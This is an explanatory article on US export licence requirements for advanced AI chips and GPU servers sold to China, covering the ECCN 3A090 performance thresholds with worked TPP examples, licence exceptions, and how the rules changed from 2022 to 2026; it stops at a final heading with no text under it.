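# US export licences for advanced GPUs and GPU servers sold to China, and the PRC End-User Statement

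## What an export licence is and why these chips need one

The United States requires a government licence to sell China its most powerful graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in modern artificial intelligence, and the servers that contain them. An export licence lets a named exporter send stated goods to a named recipient for a stated use. The requirement took effect in October 2022, and since November 2023 it has also covered deliveries in other countries to companies headquartered in China. According to the US Commerce Department's *U.S. Export Controls*, a guide for American companies that trade with China, exporters applying to sell listed goods worth more than $50,000 must generally ask the importer to obtain a PRC End-User Statement, a document from China's Ministry of Commerce that names the buyer and the intended use.

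The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 provides the legal authority for these controls. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the Act authorises the President to regulate exports, mainly through the Commerce Department. Within that department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes, applies and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR cover "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses, and some less sensitive military items. The State Department regulates exports of weapons proper. One arm of BIS drafts the rules and decides licence applications, and another investigates whether exporters comply.

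Other agencies sometimes write the rules that BIS issues. When BIS (2026) announced its latest chip rule in November, it described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took this unusual wording as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

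### Which goods and which movements the rules reach

US export rules apply to many goods outside the United States. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists as "subject to the EAR" everything in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and foreign goods that contain more than a small share of controlled American content (for shipments to China, usually more than 25 percent of the value). It also includes some goods that contain no American parts. This is important for AI chips because Nvidia, the American company that designs the best-known ones, has long had them made mainly in Taiwan.

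The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to some chips made abroad. A chip is covered if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if the factory that made it, or a major component of that factory, is a product of such technology. For advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, the rule applies whatever the destination. Advanced chip factories nearly everywhere depend on American tools, so a processor can fall under US law without ever entering the United States.

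An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* direct a company whose foreign-made item is covered to determine separately whether it needs a licence, based on the item's classification, destination, end use and end user. BIS says that "a relatively small percentage" of covered exports need a licence application.

Three kinds of movement can call for a licence:

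- An **export** is a shipment out of the United States. If the goods pass through other countries on the way, BIS treats the shipment as an export to the final destination.
- A **reexport** is a shipment of a covered item from one foreign country to another.
- An **in-country transfer** is a change in the end user or the end use of an item within one foreign country.

Sending a server from California to Shenzhen is an export. If a dealer in Dubai buys the server first and later sends it to Shenzhen, the second shipment is a reexport, and the dealer needs a licence even if the dealer has never been to the United States. If the Shenzhen buyer then sells the server to another company in the city, that is an in-country transfer.

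The last category covers goods that stay where they are but are put to a new use. Under the November rule, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if the operator starts using them to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing time did not itself fall under the EAR, because the customer receives results and no chip changes hands.

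### The four questions behind a licence decision

An exporter works out whether a licence is necessary by answering four questions, which BIS lists in BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*.

BIS keeps a catalogue of sensitive goods, the Commerce Control List, and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090, depending on measures of computing performance. Products that meet the same performance criteria but belong under another heading carry a code ending in ".z". Goods subject to the EAR but not on the list are classed as EAR99. Exporters normally classify their own products. A company that is unsure can ask BIS, which has a duty to answer, but a company that misclassifies a product on its own still needs any licence the correct classification requires.

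Whether an item needs a licence depends on its country of final destination and on the reasons for control given in its entry on the Commerce Control List. For the AI chips, the main reason is "regional stability", the legal heading under which BIS placed them in 2022.

*Who will receive it?* Sales to some recipients need a licence even when anyone else could buy the same goods without one. BIS names many of these recipients on its Entity List. AI chips are subject to a broader test, based on where the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters.

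Even an ordinary office printer needs a licence if the seller has "knowledge" that a Chinese military intelligence body will use it. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026), so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by not asking.

BIS also asks what else the other party does, a question aimed at people who finance or forward freight for weapons proliferation. That question seldom decides whether a chip sale needs a licence. The other four do, and any one of them can be enough. An advanced GPU server sold to an internet company in Shanghai needs a licence because of the item and the destination. If the same server goes to that company's subsidiary in Japan, it needs one because of who the buyer is. If it goes to a Japanese-owned data centre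 that rents a large part of its capacity to an AI developer in Beijing, it has needed one because of the use, at least since November 2026.

### Needing a licence and getting one

If a licence is necessary, BIS judges the application under a licence review policy, which the EAR set out separately from the licence requirements. In eCFR's *Regional stability*, the section that governs AI chips, the requirements are in paragraph (a) and the review policy is in paragraph (b). The usual policies range from a presumption of approval, through case-by-case review, to a presumption of denial, under which BIS refuses unless the applicant can overcome the presumption. The policy for most goods bound for China has been fairly generous, and the Commerce Department describes it as generally approving civilian items for civilian users, but AI chips are an exception.

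In January 2026, BIS changed how it reviews applications to export Nvidia's H200 to China but kept the licence requirement. The H200 is a powerful data-centre GPU, though no longer Nvidia's best, and applications to ship it to China had previously faced a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200, comparable chips and weaker ones to case-by-case review for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, provided the exporter certifies, among other things, that the sales will not delay orders from American customers. The law firm Covington notes in *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) that the chips "remain subject to" the licence requirement, so shipping H200s to Shanghai without a licence remained illegal after the change.

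BIS expected the relaxation to bring in about 100 more licence applications a year, because it reasoned that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. But the relaxation covered only exports from the United States. Reexports of the same chips to China from a third country, transfers inside China, and sales to Chinese-headquartered companies elsewhere all stayed under the presumption of denial. An H200 could therefore have a fair chance of approval if it was shipped from Texas but almost none if it was shipped from Dubai.

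The same licence requirement can also come with very different review standards for different countries. When BIS (2023) extended the chip controls to more countries, it adopted a presumption of approval for many of the new destinations and kept the presumption of denial for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Exporters to both groups had to apply for a licence, but most applications for China were likely to be refused.

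### Why Washington treats GPUs as a military matter

A GPU is a processor that performs many simple calculations at once. Engineers developed it to draw images on screens, where each pixel needs much the same arithmetic. The design also suits neural networks, because training them consists largely of multiplying very large tables of numbers. A GPU server is a computer built around several of these chips, commonly eight, with ordinary processors, memory and fast connections that let the GPUs share one task. AI companies link thousands of these servers to train a large model. They mostly buy complete systems rather than loose chips, so a control on chips alone would have been easy to get around. BIS therefore wrote the entries for chips and computers at the same time.

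These chips are not military on their face, but BIS (2022) justified controlling them in its October 2022 rule by citing what it believed China was doing with advanced computing. The uses it listed were faster and more accurate military decision-making, planning and logistics; autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming; and calculations for designing and testing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited the use of AI surveillance tools to track citizens without regard for their rights. China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, and BIS presented the controls as a way to limit China's progress in uses contrary to US interests.

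BIS's evidence was stronger for supercomputers than for commercial AI. It pointed to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List and described the grounds for listing 16 of them. Four were involved with supercomputers that the US government believed were used for nuclear explosive work, and five more were in high-performance computing with military ties. The other seven had supported China's military or its weapons programmes. These cases are serious, but they concern institutions that the government had already identified and restricted by name, so they do not by themselves explain why an online retailer should need a licence for the same chip.

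The reason is China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to let the armed forces draw on civilian companies and universities. The Commerce Department argues that the policy deliberately blurs the line between military and civilian, so an American seller may be unable to tell which customers have military links. In 2022, BIS reasoned that rules that depend on a seller knowing the end use do little when the end use is hard to discover. It used this argument for the related controls on Americans who help Chinese factories make advanced chips. Applied to GPUs, the same reasoning favours controlling chips by their computing power and destination, whoever the customer claims to be. This also restricts a great deal of ordinary business, and the rules include no estimate of how much of it would ever have reached the Chinese military.

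A year later, BIS had shifted its emphasis from calculation to AI models. In the October 2023 rule, it argued that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China seeks to build such models to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. This claim is broader than the one about supercomputers, since nearly any large AI developer trains such models. It also makes the amount of computing power important, in addition to who uses it.

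One of the comments BIS answered in 2023 came from a member of Congress, who passed on a constituent's warning that overly broad controls would damage American industry and leave a gap for foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones. BIS said that it shared the concern about the United States acting alone and that it meant to keep the controls focused. The disagreement depends on whether Chinese buyers who cannot get American chips go without or find substitutes, which is a factual question that stating the purpose of the controls cannot answer.

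By 2026 officials were citing national security both to loosen the controls and to tighten them. BIS justified the easier treatment of the H200 by the "national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI, while its November rule tightened access on the ground that renting chips abroad could defeat the limits on shipping them. Outside lawyers tend to describe the aim more broadly than the 2022 text does. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sees the controls as part of an effort to keep Chinese companies from the computing power they need for frontier AI, for civilian as well as military purposes. That reading fits the rules better than a purely military one, because they apply to commercial buyers with no known military connection.

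### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them need a licence to go to mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau, and to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there, even if it takes delivery in another country. BIS confirmed that the requirement covers these companies abroad in guidance of 31 May 2026, which the law firm Baker McKenzie reported in *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Under a policy from January, H200-class and weaker chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau can qualify for case-by-case review, while stronger chips face a presumption of denial. The changes that Morrison Foerster list in the November rule do not affect this policy. The November rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence for chips going to data centres anywhere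 in the world that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-headquartered buyers, and removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS had already declined to enforce. The foreign direct product rule still applies worldwide. BIS is accepting comments on the November changes until 19 January 2027.

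## Working out whether a chip or server is controlled

Classification starts with the chip, even for a complete server, because a server's status depends on the processors inside it. For each processor, the exporter calculates total processing performance and performance density and compares them with the limits in ECCN 3A090. For less powerful chips, classification can also depend on whether the manufacturer designed or marketed them for data centres.

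The entry covers any integrated circuit with at least one digital processing unit, not only GPUs. BIS's examples include tensor processing units, neural processors, programmable logic devices and chips built for a single application. The performance limits took their present form in October 2023, when BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced a more complicated test with two simplified paragraphs, 3A090.a and 3A090.b. The full entry appears in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Law firms' accounts of the November 2026 rule, including those in the National Law Review and in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), mention no change to the performance limits.

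### Total processing performance and performance density

Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much arithmetic a chip can do at its theoretical peak, adjusted for the precision of the numbers it works with. The operation that counts is the "multiply-accumulate", D = A × B + C, which makes up most of the work of training or running a neural network. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

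MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The formula for total processing performance (TPP) doubles it because chip makers conventionally count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Data sheets normally include that doubling already, so an exporter can usually get the TPP by multiplying the published speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length. Data sheets call this unit TOPS for whole numbers and teraflops for numbers with a decimal point. BIS gives the example of a chip that reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 TOPS at 8 bits or 300 teraflops at 16 bits.

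The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. A modern AI chip typically runs about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying speed by bit length gives much the same TPP either way. If the chip multiplies two numbers of different lengths, the TPP calculation uses the longer length. The precision of the chip's running total does not affect TPP.

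If a chip supports several bit lengths, the exporter calculates TPP for each and uses the highest result. The calculation must use the chip's theoretical maximum speed, which BIS takes to be the highest figure the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. The exporter must also add together the performance of every processing unit on the integrated circuit.

Performance density relates that total to the amount of silicon:

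Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and one packaged chip may contain several. The applicable area is the combined area, in square millimetres, of all the logic dies made with a process that uses non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in nearly all advanced processors. Memory dies do not count. The density measure matters mostly for small, efficient chips, which a buyer could otherwise combine in large numbers to match a more powerful one.

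### The limits in 3A090

A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets both conditions in any row of this table, subject to an exclusion for some products not meant for data centres.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but under 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but under 5.92 |

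A chip with a TPP under 1,600 is outside 3A090. Between 1,600 and 4,800, the result depends on density, so one chip can fall outside 3A090 while an equally fast chip that uses less silicon falls under it. Chips in either paragraph of 3A090 need a licence for China, but the distinction matters when the exporter looks for a licence exception. Many processors outside 3A090 still fall under 3A991.p, which does not by itself require a licence for an ordinary commercial buyer in China.

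### Seven chips worked through

Nvidia's data sheet for the H200 lists 1,979 teraflops at 16 bits, but a footnote says this assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Sparsity doubles the advertised speed when enough of the numbers are zeros. BIS requires the figure for dense calculation, so the exporter halves 1,979 to 989.5 and multiplies by 16. The result, 15,832, is more than three times the 4,800 limit, so the exporter doesn't need to calculate a density. The November rule's limit on remote computing, 12 million TPP in aggregate, provides a rough check. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, or 16,000 TPP each.

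The table applies the same method to six other products, using the makers' published speeds and approximate die sizes.

| Chip | Dense speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 at 8 bits | 36,000 | not needed | 3A090.a |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 at 8 bits | 20,920 | not needed | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 at 16 bits | 15,832 | not needed | 3A090.a |
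| Nvidia RTX 5090 (gaming card) | 419 at 16 bits | 6,704 | not needed | 3A090.a |
| AMD MI210 | 181 at 16 bits | 2,896 | 4.0 (724 mm²) | 3A090.b |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 at 16 bits | 2,368 | 2.9 (814 mm²) | outside 3A090 |
| Nvidia L4 | 242 at 8 bits | 1,936 | 6.6 (294 mm²) | 3A090.a |

The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) lists among the chips that need a licence. AMD's MI325X, a data-centre chip, has well over four times the TPP needed for 3A090.a. However, its TPP is just under 21,000, and since January 2026 BIS has been willing to consider some exports to China of chips below that level case by case. The L4, a small, low-power card for running trained AI models in data centres, has less computing power than the H20 but falls under the stricter paragraph because it gets that power from a much smaller die.

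Nvidia designed the H20 for China, and it falls just below the 3A090 limits. At a TPP of 2,400, a density of 1.6 would be enough for the chip to be controlled. The H20's TPP is 2,368, where the density threshold is 3.2, and its density is 2.9. The density is low because the H20 reuses the large die of the H100 family with much of its computing power unavailable. From the published numbers, an exporter would correctly conclude that the H20 is not a 3A090 chip, but in April 2025 BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence for China anyway. BIS can impose a requirement on a named company this way without changing the Commerce Control List, so an exporter of a chip close to the limits needs to ask the manufacturer about any such letters as well as data sheets.

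### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

The headline numbers in chip advertising are often the wrong ones for this purpose, and the errors run in both directions.

Forgetting to remove sparsity doubles the TPP. The H200's TPP becomes 31,664, which would wrongly put the chip above the 21,000 limit for case-by-case review. The H20's becomes 4,736, with a density of 5.8, which falls inside 3A090.b. An exporter who made this mistake would apply under the wrong heading or give up a sale the rules treat more leniently, but would not ship a restricted chip without a licence.

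Choosing the wrong bit length can be more serious. The H200's data sheet also lists 67 teraflops at 32 bits, the traditional measure for general scientific work. Multiplying 67 by 32 gives a TPP of only 2,144 and a density of 2.6, which would put the chip outside 3A090. But TPP must be the highest result across all the bit lengths the chip supports.

The opposite mistake is to multiply a speed at one precision by the bit length of another. Nvidia advertises a server with eight B200s at 144 petaflops (144,000 trillion operations per second), or 18,000 teraflops a chip. That speed is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity, so someone who assumed 8 bits would calculate a TPP of 144,000 for each chip. The correct calculation halves 18,000 to remove sparsity and multiplies by 4, which gives 36,000, the same as the 8-bit calculation in the table.

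When a package contains more than one die, both the performance and the silicon area have to cover the full package. The B200 has two large dies that work as one processor. An exporter who counted only one would report a TPP of 18,000, under the 21,000 limit, and might apply for a licence as though the chip belonged with the H200, when it faces a presumption of denial. AMD's MI325X has eight small compute dies, each with a TPP of about 2,600. Dividing the TPP of one die by the area of the whole package would give a performance density near 1, and the chip would wrongly appear to need no licence.

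### Chips not sold for data centres

BIS excludes a chip from 3A090.a and 3A090.b, whatever its performance density, if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres and its TPP is under 4,800. In practice, the exclusion is for gaming and workstation cards, which also pack a lot of performance into small dies.

Whether a chip is controlled can depend on its intended market. Nvidia's RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, uses the same die design as the L4 but runs it faster, with a TPP of about 2,570 and a performance density of 8.7. It would fall under 3A090.a if Nvidia sold it for data centres, but it is excluded as a gaming card. The slower L4 needs a licence for export to Shanghai.

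A chip loses the exclusion if it is either designed or marketed for data centres, so a seller's advertising can disqualify it. However, a buyer can still install hundreds of gaming cards in a server room. BIS limits this risk with a TPP ceiling of 4,800, above which even a gaming card falls under 3A090.a. The RTX 5090 is over the ceiling. Nvidia made a slower version for the Chinese market, the RTX 5090 D, with a TPP of about 4,750.

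### Boards, servers and the ".z" paragraphs

ECCN 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain at least one chip meeting the limits in 3A090. A product containing a 3A090.a chip falls under 4A090.a, and one containing a 3A090.b chip falls under 4A090.b.

The limits apply to each chip separately, not to the server's combined total. A server with a single H200 falls under 4A090.a. A server with eight H20s falls outside the entry because none of its chips reaches the limits, even though its combined TPP of nearly 19,000 is higher than the H200 server's.

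Buyers often purchase something between a loose chip and a finished server. Nvidia, for instance, supplies server makers with a board that carries eight connected GPUs, and the server maker adds the rest of the machine. The board is an electronic assembly, so it is already a 4A090 product, and it remains controlled after it is built into a server. Taking the server apart doesn't change the board's status, although the case and power supply would fall outside 4A090 if shipped without any GPUs. The National Law Review explains that, under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made 3A090 chip that is subject to the EAR remains so after someone builds it into a foreign-made board or server.

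Some products that contain these chips are classified under other entries on the Commerce Control List. Servers commonly encrypt data, for example, and products with encryption have their own entries, such as 5A002 and the less restrictive 5A992. BIS's 2022 rule used a general phrase to cover any other listed item, even a server under 5A992, that met the performance limits, and exporters had to work out which items those were. In October 2023 BIS replaced the phrase with a new paragraph, designated ".z", in each of nine entries. Two of the nine entries are for software. The new paragraphs in the other seven are 3A001.z, 4A003.z, 4A004.z, 4A005.z, 5A002.z, 5A004.z and 5A992.z.

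A server full of H200s may therefore appear on its paperwork as 4A090.a or 5A992.z, depending on its other functions, and the licence requirement for China is the same. Customs officers and buyers should check for the suffix, because a supplier who describes an eight-GPU H200 server as plain "5A992" has classified it wrongly. BIS states that a chip excluded from 3A090 because it is a gaming chip does not bring a computer into 4A090 or a ".z" paragraph, so a desktop computer with an RTX 4070 Ti is not subject to these controls.

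Total TPP does matter when the exporter applies for a licence. The regulations as of August 2026, reproduced by CustomsMobile, a site that republishes US trade rules, require applicants to state the aggregate TPP of each item. For a server with eight H200s, that is 8 × 15,832, or 126,656. WilmerHale describes the 12 million limit for overseas data centres as applying to the total TPP of all the advanced chips and listed equipment in a group.

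### High-bandwidth memory

AI processors need data very quickly, and most of the powerful ones get it from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) added a control on HBM, which is now 3A090.c. The control uses "memory bandwidth density" instead of TPP, because memory does no arithmetic of the kind TPP measures. This density is the speed at which the memory can move data, in gigabytes per second, divided by the area of the package or stack in square millimetres. The control covers anything above 2. A stack of HBM3, the generation in Nvidia's H100, moves about 819 gigabytes a second from roughly 110 square millimetres, a density above 7. The limit also covers older generations, and it applies whether or not the product conforms to the industry's HBM standard.

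3A090.c is aimed at high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold on its own, which a Chinese chip maker could attach to a processor of its own design. It does not apply to memory already inside a package whose main function is processing. The H20 contains HBM, for example, but an exporter judges it by TPP and density like any other processor. Memory attached to an interface chip that does little more than pass data in and out still counts as memory. 3A090.c also does not affect servers, because BIS leaves the memory limit out of the test for ".z" items. The licence requirement covers China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo.

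### When a factory must assume the worst

Exporters of finished chips can look up the performance figures on a data sheet. A contract manufacturer that makes chips to a customer's design can measure the silicon but depends on the customer for those figures, and a customer trying to evade the rules has a reason to understate them. In January 2025, BIS therefore required chip factories, and the companies that package and test chips, to presume that an advanced logic chip is a 3A090.a data-centre chip unless shown otherwise. An advanced logic chip is broadly one made at the 16/14-nanometre generation or later. The presumption does not apply to anyone else in the supply chain.

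As BIS set the rule out in February 2025, a factory could rebut the presumption in three ways. It could rely on performance figures from a chip designer with approved or authorised status. If it packaged the chip itself outside China and Macau, it could certify that the product had fewer than 30 billion transistors, with a higher limit in later years for chips without HBM. Or an approved packaging company could certify this. A factory can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the transistor density of its process. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a die of 300 square millimetres reaches 30 billion.

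The November 2026 rule stopped many customers from using the two transistor-counting routes. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS says the rule is meant to oversee companies from certain countries that use chip factories elsewhere. According to the National Law Review, it applies where the designer or its ultimate parent is in a country to which exports of advanced chips need a licence, including China and the five countries BIS added in November. These designers generally have to be approved or authorised before a factory can treat their chips as outside the advanced-chip controls. Holland & Knight notes that designers headquartered in Israel cannot get authorised status and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

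### The licence exceptions NAC and ACA

A licence exception lets an exporter ship an item that would otherwise need a licence, if certain conditions are met. Two exceptions relate directly to the less powerful chips in 3A090. Both cover chips in 3A090.b that are designed or marketed for data centres, and chips in 3A090.a that are not for data centres but have a TPP of 4,800 or more. Neither covers HBM or any data-centre chip in 3A090.a. Computers containing eligible chips can also qualify.

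Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) is the licence exception that can be used for China. BIS created it in October 2023. The exporter notifies BIS before shipping, and BIS has 25 days to reply that the sale may go ahead or that the exporter must apply for a licence. The exporter cannot treat silence as permission, and BIS can refuse the exception for a particular customer. BIS confirmed in *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* (2024) that the duty to notify also covers finished products. A Chinese order for gaming computers containing RTX 5090 cards therefore needs a notification, just as an order for the cards alone would.

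Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) requires no advance notice, but it does not cover shipments to China or Macau, or to companies headquartered there that take delivery elsewhere. It is for other controlled destinations, such as Vietnam or Saudi Arabia. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule*, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 widened the list of countries eligible for ACA and changed NAC's notification procedure. The rule did not make China eligible for ACA.

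NAC could therefore cover an MI210 or an RTX 5090 for a Chinese buyer, but not an H200, MI325X, B200 or L4. The L4 is excluded because it is a data-centre product in 3A090.a, even though it has less than a third of the RTX 5090's computing power.

A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and Holland & Knight list two licence exceptions that the November rule abolished, Artificial Intelligence Authorization and Low Processing Performance. Neither lists NAC or ACA. However, unless BIS provides otherwise, the rule bars exporters from using any licence exception to supply an overseas data centre covered by the new control on remote computing. A chip that could go to Shenzhen after a notification may therefore need a full licence to go to a data centre in Johor that serves Chinese companies on a large scale.

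## How the licence requirement changed from 2022 to 2026

Since August 2022, BIS has repeatedly widened the licence requirement for AI chips, usually because chip makers had designed products that fell just below the limits or because Chinese buyers had found another way to get the same computing power. The two best-known relaxations, for Nvidia's H20 in August 2025 and its H200 in January 2026, kept the licence requirement and only made approval more likely.

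### The letters of August 2022

The controls started with private letters to Nvidia and AMD. On 26 August 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export its A100 data-centre GPU or its forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. According to ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* (2022), the requirement also covered systems containing those chips and any future Nvidia chip that matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. AMD received a similar instruction. According to Reuters' *AMD says U.S. told it to stop shipping top AI chip* (2022), AMD said it could no longer ship its MI250 to China but believed its older MI100 was unaffected.

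Export lawyers call these "is informed" letters. Several sections of the EAR allow BIS to impose a licence requirement on a company by informing it that its shipments carry an unacceptable risk of reaching a prohibited use or user. In this case the stated risk was a "military end use" or "military end user" in China. BIS can act within days, without publishing anything or inviting comments, and the letter binds only the company that receives it. The August letters became public because Nvidia and AMD had to inform their shareholders. Nvidia warned in a filing that it could lose up to $400 million in sales (Fortune, 2022).

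A letter to one company was a poor way to control a type of product, because a competitor with an equally fast chip could have kept selling to the same customers until BIS wrote to it as well. Distributors also had no published limit to consult. Six weeks after the letter, BIS issued a rule that applied to every seller.

### The October 2022 rule and the A800 and H800

The October 2022 rule created ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090 and required a licence to send the chips and computers they covered to China, including Hong Kong. It also set a presumption of denial for licence applications. The chip provisions took effect on 21 October, two weeks after the first controls on chip-making machinery. At a public briefing later that month, officials of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) said they would also consider foreign availability, meaning whether a Chinese buyer could get an equivalent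 product from a supplier outside US control. BIS extended the licence requirement to Macau in January 2023.

The original version of 3A090 turned the August letter's comparison with the A100 into two numerical thresholds, and it covered only chips that met both. A chip's processing performance, which BIS calculated in much the same way as today's TPP, had to reach 4,800. The chip also had to be able to exchange data with chips other than memory at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 only just met both thresholds. Its 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits gave a processing performance of 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

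The transfer rate matters because the GPUs that train a large AI model have to exchange intermediate results at every step, and they spend more time waiting when the links are slow. But the control covered only chips that met both conditions, and lowering the transfer rate was the easier way for a manufacturer to avoid it.

Nvidia responded within weeks with the A800, an A100 with the links between chips slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, which followed in 2023, was an H100 with the links cut from 900 to 400. Both kept the full speed of the originals in the low-precision arithmetic that AI models use. AMD had less business in China to protect, and Fortune (2024) contrasts Nvidia's immediate response with AMD's silence about any similar plans.

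The slower links could have had only a modest effect on training time. An A800 would take one and a half times as long as an A100 to exchange the same data, so if an A100 spent a fifth of each training step on the exchange and the rest calculating, the whole step would take 10 percent longer on an A800. The H800's links were cut more deeply, and under the same assumption a step would take 25 percent longer than on an H100. The real penalty depends on the model and on how well engineers arrange the work, but a buyer could make up for a slowdown of this size by ordering more chips, and no rule limited how many it could order.

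Because the rule applied to goods bound for China, a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country could in most cases buy H100s without a licence. The government addressed part of this gap by letter as well. According to Nvidia (2026), officials told the company in July 2023 that it needed a licence to sell some A100 and H100 products to certain customers and regions, including some countries in the Middle East.

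### October 2023: computing power replaces transfer rate

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its revision on 17 October 2023. BIS later said it had learned that some chips not covered by the 2022 rule were nearly as capable of training AI models as the chips it covered. The revision dropped the transfer rate from the test and relied on TPP and performance density. The A800 and H800, with TPPs of 4,992 and 15,832, now exceeded the limit regardless of their transfer rates. Nvidia's list of affected products also included the L4, the L40 and the RTX 4090, a gaming card.

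BIS also extended the requirement to many more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and to Chinese-headquartered companies in any country. For buyers in the newly added countries, BIS mostly applied a presumption of approval. The only new leniency towards China was licence exception NAC, and most of the chips it covered had previously needed neither a licence nor a notification, because their links were too slow to trigger the 2022 requirement.

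Industry had asked for a simpler rule and more time. One commenter on the 2022 rule argued that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it. The Bureau of Industry and Security disagreed, but said it had rewritten 3A090 partly to make the calculation easier. It argued that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for supercomputers. The 2023 rule allowed a 30-day delay, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the requirement applied immediately to its most powerful data-centre chips.

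Both companies then designed new chips for China. In March 2024, Fortune reported that AMD had tried to sell the MI309, a reduced version of its MI300 series, but US officials had told it the chip still needed a licence. Nvidia's H20 fell just outside 3A090, and Nvidia sold it in China without a licence for about a year.

Nvidia designed the H20 in nearly the opposite way to the A800. The 2022 test measured link speed, so Nvidia had slowed the A800's links and kept its computing power. The 2023 test measured only computing power, so Nvidia cut the H20's to about 15 percent of the H100's and kept the fast links. It also gave the H20 more memory than the H100, and faster memory, at 4,000 gigabytes a second against about 3,350. This suits the H20 to running a finished model rather than training one, because generating each word or part of a word typically requires the chip to read all the model's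 parameters from memory. An H20 can read a 70-gigabyte model about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times, so the H20 can produce text faster for a single user despite having much less computing power.

### Memory, chip factories and the worldwide rule

On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules again, partly in response to China's efforts to make its own AI chips. It cited Chinese officials' goal of an "independent and controllable" semiconductor industry. Chinese firms could design processors, but three companies, two South Korean and one American, supplied nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). From 31 December, HBM sold on its own needed a licence for China, and the foreign direct product rule extended this requirement to the South Korean suppliers. The H20, whose memory is built in, stayed on sale.

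In January 2025, BIS began presuming that an advanced logic chip is controlled unless its factory can show otherwise. Since October 2023, it had only told factories to be suspicious of any design that combined HBM with more than 50 billion transistors. It then found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the 3A090 limits. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful product.

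BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. It required a licence to send the most powerful data-centre chips anywhere in the world and sorted countries into three tiers. A small group of close allies could buy fairly freely. Most countries were in the middle tier, where each was limited to 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with larger amounts for data-centre operators that BIS approved. The rule also introduced a licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced AI models, the numbers that a model learns in training. China was in the bottom tier, and direct sales there still required a licence and faced a presumption of denial. The rule was meant to stop chips from reaching Chinese users through other countries. BIS gave companies until 15 May to comply.

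### The H20 letter and the 15 percent share

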